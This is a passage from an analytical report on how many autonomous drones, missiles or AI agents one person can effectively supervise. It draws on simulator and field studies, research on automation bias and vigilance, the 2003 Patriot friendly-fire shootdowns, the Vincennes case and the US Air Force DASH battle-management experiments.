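The correction is rough because it treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator is idle and hasn't noticed a problem, but when machines wait in a queue, the operator is already busy with another machine, so the formula in effect counts the same minute twice. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit and don't claim that it predicts exactly how many drones a person can control.

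They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, none of whom had flown drones operationally. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. Different people used four versions of the planning display:

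- a text table of targets and times;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- the timeline with computer suggestions for spreading out busy periods;
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Dealing with a drone took 82 seconds on average, and the average queuing time was 35 seconds. Delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds and made up 63% of all delay in the easy sessions and 72% in the hard ones. Including the delays in the formula cut the predicted capacity in the hard sessions by as much as 67%, depending on the display, and by 36% even with the fourth display, where the software did most of the work.

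Unexpectedly, users of the third display became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had. Only three people used each display, so the comparison is weak evidence about which display is best, but it does suggest that an aid meant to reduce the workload can become one more thing to attend to.

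### Why people fall behind before they are fully busy

Even a supervisor who notices every problem immediately will fall behind if the machines need help at irregular times. Several may need help at once, and then none for minutes. The supervisor can't use the quiet minutes to get ahead, because the next problems haven't happened yet.

A standard queueing calculation shows how fast the delays grow. It uses the same machines as before, with neglect time averaging 10 minutes and interaction time averaging 1 minute, but lets both vary at random. It also assumes that the supervisor never misses a problem or takes a break.

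| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for attention | Machines waiting or being served, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 19 seconds | 0.5 |
| 6 | 52% | 38 seconds | 0.8 |
| 8 | 66% | 65 seconds | 1.4 |
| 11 | 84% | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 2.6 |
| 16 | 98% | 5 minutes 22 seconds | 6.2 |

With 11 machines, the number the basic formula allows, the supervisor still has some free time, but two or three machines are performing badly at any moment. Going from 8 machines to 11 doubles the wait for help. With 16, more than a third of the machines are waiting for help or have only just begun to get it.

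Experiments suggest a similar limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The supervisor in the table reaches that point with between 8 and 9 machines. The 70% figure is a rule of thumb based only on time, so an hour of routine approvals counts the same as an hour of difficult decisions.

It is still useful for checking a staffing plan. A supervisor who receives one decision a minute and should be busy no more than 70% of the time has 42 seconds for each one. That may be enough to confirm a new waypoint, but it is about half the time people in the drone experiment needed for a typical intervention. Ten machines per supervisor would therefore be too many if each decision were that hard.

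Supervisors in a war also have other work. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a study in which people had to find and shoot targets as a vehicle's gunner, look after a ground robot and answer messages from the crew. They performed worse when doing several complex tasks at once, and it helped when the robot could drive itself much of the time. A fan-out calculated for someone with no other duties would be too high for that gunner.

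### What people managed in simulators

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 review that described drone control as nested loops, also lists the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of several simulator studies. The table groups these results by how much of the navigation and mission decision-making the software handled.

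| What one person supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small drone | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Software, with approval | Person | 2 |
| Drones in two separate research programmes | Software, with approval or a veto | Software, with approval | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offers options or one suggestion | 5 |
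| Search munitions that coordinate among themselves | Software | Software, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Airliners under air traffic control | Software, with a veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software | Software, with approval | 12 |

In every study, software kept the vehicle in stable flight. One person can supervise more vehicles when software also handles navigation, and the number stays around four or five while people approve routes and mission decisions. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as fixed limits. They assigned the levels of automation after the fact, from studies designed to answer other questions. In most of the studies, expert observers judged whether performance was acceptable.

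The missile result comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to urgent new targets while messages interrupted them. The 2007 review reports that these operators could control up to 12 missiles, while Chen and colleagues report that 16 was the limit before performance fell, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers handled well in other research. The two accounts may define the limit differently, as either the highest number people could handle or the lowest at which they began to struggle.

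Both numbers are high because the task is narrow. A cruise missile flies one way, steers itself and has little fuel or time to spare, so the operator can do little except choose its target. Under pressure, operators also often redirected a missile that was good enough for the new target when a better one was available, according to Chen and colleagues. This shortcut doesn't lower the score in a test that counts only whether a missile hits the target, but in a real campaign it might use up the missile that a commander needs an hour later.

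Another experiment in the 2007 review shows how much the number of drones one person can control depends on how control is measured. Researchers tested people with four, six and eight combat drones whose software proposed plans for them to accept, reject or replace. The operators got used to proposals that were usually correct and began to accept them automatically. With more automation, the drones destroyed more things that were not targets. An operator who approves every proposal can nominally control a great many drones. The final design limited each person to four.

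The best number was lower still when researchers measured fuel use, missed targets and delays from slow human decisions in the air-defence mission, instead of relying on expert opinion. Their model predicted the best results with two to four drones, and much worse performance beyond about five. The number of vehicles that gives the best result therefore differs from the most a person can handle, and a planner who wants good decisions should care more about the best result.

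Supervising machines is also easier in a simulator than in operations. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, note that the Predator programme had limited success in having one crew fly several aircraft, and that control stations of the time had difficulty supporting even one vehicle. Those stations are now old, and better software could well have raised the limit. But a number from a simulator, where the radio link works and nobody is hurt by a mistake, still needs testing in the field.

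### One commander and a swarm of 100 robots

The largest field result comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for using robot swarms in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that a single human can.

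The swarm combined small flying drones and wheeled ground robots. Its commander worked indoors, out of sight of the machines, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the training town. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases. The commander gave a signal to start a phase, which could send out dozens of machines at once. To add a task, the commander could point at a building and order the swarm to survey it. Software then chose suitable machines nearby, and those machines planned their own routes. If two got in each other's way, they first tried to resolve the conflict themselves.

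Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more on a scale of 100 counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores, or about 3%, reached that level. The average was about 47.

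The 3% figure is less reliable than it looks. The team could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so the score for visual work, which must be a large part of commanding a swarm through a headset, came from a model of a different task. The noise meter failed in every shift, and the team filled the gaps with plausible random values. Stress seems to have raised some scores, because it speeds up the heart regardless of workload, and the commanders usually rated their own workload lower than the algorithm did. The true figure may therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

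The figure of 100 also includes many simulated vehicles, which appeared in the headset beside the real ones. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical machines, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. Rain moved one day's shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. The largest swarm, with 140 physical machines in the launch area, had two commanders, who divided the town between them. The sensors recorded only one of the two, and that person's score never reached overload.

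The averages also hide short periods of overload. On the day important visitors came to watch, the team spent half an hour trying to get every machine moving at once. During that time, 16% of the scores reached overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of the shift. The commander was trying to free blocked vehicles and work out whether returning drones had finished their tasks or been disabled by the simulated enemy.

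The longest overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when hardly anything was flying. The communications network had failed repeatedly, and the commander was trying to get the system to respond with only 30 simulated vehicles. Later that shift, some of the older drones began falling out of the sky in strong wind. The display was not receiving their positions, and the commander could not order them home until the connection was working again. Both episodes suggest that the number of machines matters less than whether they behave as expected, so 30 machines may overload a supervisor who could easily handle 100 on a better day.

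### Why the numbers are so far apart

A person who commands a group of machines as one object has fewer things to supervise than there are machines. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation on fan-out, criticises older models for assuming that the person deals with one machine at a time. If a group of 20 drones runs for 10 minutes on an order that takes 1 minute to give, the formula gives a limit of 11 groups per person, or 220 drones. This works as long as the drones in each group need the same decision.

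The advantage disappears when the supervisor has to tell the machines apart. One of the OFFSET commanders described feeling "red lined" when it was no longer safe to let the software pick the vehicles. The software was assigning real and simulated vehicles to the same tasks, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew standing nearby. Although the swarm had not grown, the commander had to go through the launch area and select simulated drones one by one.

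The commander otherwise had to make few judgments of that kind during the exercise. Printed tags stood in for enemy fighters, civilians, bombs and intelligence, and each drone identified a tag by looking up its number, so the commander did not have to decide from a blurred picture whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. This was a sensible way to test swarming without first building a target-recognition system, but it removed the kind of decision that would take a supervisor the most time in a real city.

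Other people did much of the supervising. Safety spotters watched the machines in the field, and a separate crew changed batteries, which on many of the drones lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Someone else ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. The team leader sometimes told the commander which task to give next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of another OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the health of the swarm, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander in that team did not personally direct the swarm. In such results, "one person" means that one person gave the orders. Counting everyone who had to attend to the robots, the ratio of robots to people was much lower.

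The number of machines one supervisor can handle also depends on how varied they are. Nearly all the studies in the 2007 review each used vehicles of one type doing one kind of job. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues suggest that the mix of tasks may limit a supervisor more than the number of vehicles. They see the same problem in headquarters, where staff who follow several chat channels at once often do their main job worse. A battalion officer who oversees a supply planner, a surveillance drone and an air-defence battery may therefore reach the limit with three systems, although a missile operator can manage 12 missiles.

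### What "one to a hundred" says about oversight

Oregon State University, where Adams works, announced the result under the title *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. The exercise is good evidence that two expert operators could supervise a swarm in the sense of launching it, giving it tasks and completing a mission with it. But simple arithmetic makes the claim implausible if "supervise" means checking what the individual robots decide.

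A supervisor who is busy 70% of the time has 42 minutes of attention in an hour, or 25 seconds for each of 100 machines. An intervention took 82 seconds in the four-drone experiment. At that rate, the supervisor could deal with about 31 machines an hour and would need more than three hours to get to all 100 once. The OFFSET shifts lasted between one and three and a half hours. The two tasks were different, so the comparison is approximate, but the interface would have to be many times faster before one person could oversee each machine individually. With 100 machines, one person can oversee the plan, the groups and a few exceptions. Control of the rest depends on the limits that people set beforehand and on the software's ability to pick out the machines that need attention.

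Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, which show whether the commander was coping. But a commander who fails to notice a mistake may feel no strain. In the four-drone experiment, the longest delays came from problems that operators did not know they had. A commander can therefore have low workload scores and successful missions despite poor oversight.

The same ambiguity affects teams of AI agents. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to draft a plan and an officer needs 5 minutes to check it properly. The formula gives a fan-out of 3. If the officer only skims each plan for 30 seconds, the fan-out rises to 21, although neither the agents nor the officer has improved. Faster agents also reduce the number one officer can supervise. If each agent finishes in 1 minute and a proper check still takes 5, the fan-out falls to 1.2, and checking a single agent's plans takes up most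 of the officer's time.

Software developers claim to coordinate larger and larger teams. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that their company's system coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. This is an engineering result, and an armed force cannot infer from it how many aircraft a person can oversee.

A direct test would put known mistakes into an exercise. Some drones could be assigned the wrong building, a few tags could carry the wrong label, and one group could quietly stop searching part of its area. Observers would record how many mistakes the commander caught, how long each took to catch, and whether there was still time to act. Repeating the exercise with 10, 30 and 100 machines would show how quickly the share of caught mistakes falls as the swarm grows. An armed force could then set the number of machines per supervisor based on how many missed mistakes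 it is willing to accept.

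## Why do supervisors miss failures in automation they are watching?

Psychologists have tested supervisors with planted mistakes since the 1940s, usually in simpler settings than a swarm exercise. People miss failures, or respond too late, for several reasons. Their attention can fade when little happens. They can be alert but complacent, checking a machine too rarely because it usually works. They can show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence. Even when they notice a failure, they may need time to work out what is going on because they have only been watching, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

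Military writers often treat complacency and automation bias as the same thing. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, for example, Cowen and Williams (2021) use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters in practice because a well-rested crew can still follow a wrong label, and even a sceptical crew can stop paying attention at four in the morning.

### Attention that fades

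During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four during the second, then got only slightly worse. The jumps were easy to see, but the task was hard because they were rare and the watch was long.

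*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, cites research that found even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to stay alert, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean.

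In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the army's air defence school, asked the laboratory how to make missile crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", as Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars*. Vane had in mind the two friendly aircraft that Patriot crews shot down in 2003. Fading attention explains those cases less well than he implied.

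### Checking a reliable machine too little

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers keep an aircraft on course, manage its fuel and watch its engine gauges in a simple flight simulator. Software found and fixed most engine faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

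In one experiment, volunteers watched gauges for software failures while doing two other jobs. Those whose software had constant reliability caught about a third of the failures, while those whose software varied in reliability caught about four fifths. In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and the problem disappeared. The volunteers in the first experiment had been able to see the failures but had spent their attention on the other two jobs.

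An officer supervising ten machines should look least often at the one that fails least. This becomes complacency when the officer looks less often than the failures warrant, and constant reliability makes that likely because nothing prompts the officer to look again. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also found across other studies that people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

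A more reliable machine can therefore make its remaining failures more dangerous. Fewer failures may still mean fewer accidents overall, but a low failure rate is no evidence that the supervisor will catch the failures that remain.

### Following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, the person acts on a warning or recommendation that is wrong.

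Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses, along with gauges they knew were always right. The other half had only the gauges. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in roughly two thirds of cases.

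Students in a simulator have little at stake, so the military evidence is of more interest. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow bad advice or reject good advice from the algorithm. The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

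The result is encouraging but limited. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. That was too short for participants to get bored or to build the trust that comes from months of using a system that has never been wrong. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a missile crew usually sees the computer's label from the start.

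Doctors trained to use AI still diagnosed less accurately when its advice contained errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The doctors knew that the model could be wrong, but they still had to work out which advice to trust.

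### Taking over after only watching

To take over from a machine, a person needs situational awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects situational awareness.

In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people chose routes for a car with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The help ranged over five levels, from none to full automation, in which the system made the decisions itself. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had chosen routes without help. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant.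 People who had kept some part in the decision did better. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working something out to watching a machine do it.

The problem gets worse over the years as skills fade. Hawley and colleagues warn that the first generation to supervise an automated system often relies on skills it learned by doing the job manually, which its successors never learn. Crews also talk to each other less when the machine coordinates for them, so they may be out of practice at working together when it stops.

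Supervisors sometimes miss a failure because the automation compensates for it. Cowen and Williams describe an unmanned boat that increases engine power because seaweed has fouled its propeller. The boat stays on schedule, so a supervisor who watches its speed and position sees nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit. The supervisor needs a display that shows how much the automation is compensating, because watching speed and position more closely would not help.

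### The price of more automation

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance while the automation worked, and it tended to reduce people's workload. It also reduced their situational awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed.

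The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. This suggests that a crew should be better able to recover from a failure when software only labels aircraft than when it also selects the target. AI agents in a headquarters make the same shift when they go from merging reports to proposing plans.

Eighteen experiments are not many, and most of this research takes place in laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when the automation fails. The disagreement matters for armed forces because professionals who work in teams and know the plant may cope with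 failures that students could not, in which case the laboratory results would exaggerate the danger. But few armies give their operators the years of practice required in a nuclear control room.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and all three people aboard died.

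The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As the aircraft began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the error to programmed criteria that covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and that were broad enough to fit the Tornado's flight path. The aircraft's transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic query with a friendly code, also had a fault that its crew didn't know about.

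The soldiers in the battery were watching for ballistic missiles. They saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming at them, queried the transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide according to the British inquiry, or less than 10 seconds according to Hawley, though it isn't clear when either period starts. They fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

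The crew had few other ways to check. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and did not have the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. They did check for a transponder reply, but getting none was not independent confirmation, because Patriot's computer already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile.

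The British inquiry listed firing doctrine and training among the contributory factors. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised against generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible because the crew's procedures involved trusting the system's label, which was wrong.

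The Patriot crew saw the symbol and responded to it, so this was not a failure of vigilance. Automation bias is a better explanation, but only a partial one, because the crew had hardly any correct information available, unlike the students in the simulated cockpit, who ignored correct gauges.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that someone could check a target before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near where the missile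 should have been and found the F/A-18.

According to Hawley, the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. That is an out-of-the-loop error, and the second look that was meant to prevent an accident gave him the chance to make it. Central Command concluded more simply that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If operators at all three sites were looking at the same false track, their agreement added little evidence that it was a missile.

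Investigators also disagreed about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, without giving details. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and says that both crews did what they were trained to do.

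### What the inquiries said about trust and training

The army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgment. According to an internal briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

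Hawley traces the problem further back, to designers, trainers and commanders. Patriot's computer had misclassified aircraft in earlier tests, but the crews' training did not cover this. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 then encouraged the army to trust it without question. Hawley drafted a warning about this in 1992, an early version of the report he later published with Mares and Giammanco. His diagnosis is more credible because he made it before the accidents, but he also has a personal interest in having been right.

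The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought the Patriot system's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. Patriot units there faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights.

"Trust the system" was bad advice even for a very accurate system. Suppose the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. It would be right about 99.99% of friendly flights, but only about 69% of its missile warnings would be correct, and a crew that sees a warning needs to know the second figure.

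The board recommended more operator involvement and control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and none caused damage. Crews might not have managed that if they had stopped to question every warning.

### When the crew was wrong and the data were right

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down and killed all 290 people aboard.

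The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported a military code and believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed and suggested that stress and concentration on the expected attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

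Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's findings support a weaker claim, that the crew misread correct data more than they overruled a correct recommendation. Aegis supplied the correct altitude and code, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. The ship's displays also gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to compare readings during a battle.

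The Vincennes case is still a strong argument for automation. Software that compared successive altitudes and displayed "climbing" in large letters could have led the crew to question their belief before they fired. The Defense Science Board's remedy for Patriot would not have helped, because the crew were already thoroughly involved in the decision. Hawley also accepts that a high degree of automation is necessary against a large missile attack, because crews who intervene too often could be overwhelmed.

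Such mistakes have continued despite later improvements. *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes one from December 2024, when USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F and narrowly missed another.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

One proposal is to show people the reasoning behind the machine's recommendations. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* with people who supervised several unmanned vehicles. Software recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was sometimes wrong. People chose better when the display also gave the reasons for the recommendations, and better still when it showed which parts were uncertain. Their workload did not measurably increase.

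Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. An explanation seems to help most when people can check it. Telling the people who fired on the Tornado that it was a missile because it was descending fast and did not reply would have given them no new information, but telling them that it matched a broad worldwide category and no known Iraqi missile might have made them wait.

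Another remedy is to let people experience failures in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it make mistakes during training. That half later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis, so the training reduced complacency more clearly than it prevented this error. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect on the error.

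After 2003 the army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But a 2006 test of new software produced friendly-fire errors similar to those in Iraq, after training that Hawley's team considered inadequate. In 2017 Hawley was still reporting such errors, especially when tests went off-script into situations crews had not practised. Planted failures may therefore need to vary widely so that crews don't just learn another drill. They also need to be rare enough to seem realistic. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which trust recovered slowly after a failure, so too many planted failures could teach a crew to ignore a system that is usually right.

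Rotating people can counter fading attention. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. But each person who returns to the screen has to work out the situation again, so changing over in the middle of a crisis could create the out-of-the-loop problem that rotation was meant to avoid. Armies also rotate soldiers between jobs, which is harmful because, according to Hawley, Patriot operators do not stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient.

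Active tasks give the supervisor part of the work back. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy returned the engine-monitoring job to people for ten minutes midway through a session. Those people later caught more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. Cowen and Williams favour a related arrangement, in which the machine requires the operator to examine alternatives and give consent before it acts, but they offer no measurements of how well it works.

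In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people make decisions about meals with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing its answer, some had to ask for the answer, and some had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who were given an answer with an explanation, but they still followed it fairly often. They liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that tired crews would look for ways around them.

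These remedies all work only if people can learn how a particular system tends to fail, which is harder with AI agents. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can adjust their reliance on a system only if they have a stable record of its performance, and an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently from one week to the next without any announced update. A crew that trained on an agent's mistakes in March may be looking for the wrong ones in June. Most of the remedies also take time at the moment of decision. An officer reviewing an agent's plan for next week has time to form an opinion before reading it, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most.

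## What oversight is left when machines decide faster than people can review?

A person can review a machine's decision only in the time that remains after sensors, software and networks have done their work. A time budget shows how much that is:

Time for a person = time until the action must happen − detection − transmission − display

The time left for people has to cover both understanding the situation and deciding what to do. The deadline is the last moment when the action would still work, which can be well before the event. For instance, a ship has to fire long before an incoming missile arrives because the interceptor needs time to reach it.

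### A planned strike and an incoming missile

People can have a good deal of time to review a planned strike. In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, military staff had an hour for problems that included planning an airstrike, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Suppose collecting, sending and displaying the data takes 10 minutes of that hour. Staff in the experiment needed about 19 minutes to write their options by hand, which would leave 31 minutes to check them and choose. If software wrote the options in one minute, staff would have 49 minutes.

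Missile defence can leave a commander only seconds to decide. Houthi forces in Yemen began firing ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that he could see such a missile one to two minutes out and then had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave the missile's speed as about 3,000 miles an hour, so it covers about 12 miles in 15 seconds. The captain therefore has at most a quarter of the warning time to decide. Much of the rest is presumably needed to track the missile and for the interceptor to reach it.

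Smith said that his crew was proficient enough to act in 15 seconds. Practice can prepare a crew to give a quick yes or no on a threat it recognises, but 15 seconds is too short to investigate an unfamiliar one.

Land-based crews have a similar problem. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. Those times run from launch to impact, so crews had less time than that to decide. In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement.

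Faster software can give a planning staff another 18 minutes, but it helps people much less when a missile's speed sets the deadline.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 to test how much time planning software saves. In each of these Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), several companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. American and Canadian battle managers took part in the first experiment, and British ones had joined by the third.

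*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force release, reports that in the first comparison, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Their average decision time fell sevenfold. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the run without the software came first.

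| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Working out which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Teams decided seven times faster with software | Software made about as many errors as people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing weapons for a target | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. Software: 10 in about 8 seconds | Error rates about equal; one tool's recommendations were about 70% valid |
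| DASH 3, September 2025 | Writing whole courses of action | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | People: 48% valid. Best tool: 97% |

The speed figures for the second experiment come from Major General Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By his figures, the software was 120 times faster per batch and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a speed-up of only sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The three figures evidently measure different things, and a speed-up means little without knowing which steps were timed.

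Claude also said that some of the software's plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud. Such a plan looks reasonable until someone compares the weapon's sensor with the weather, and a reviewer with a few seconds would probably miss the problem.

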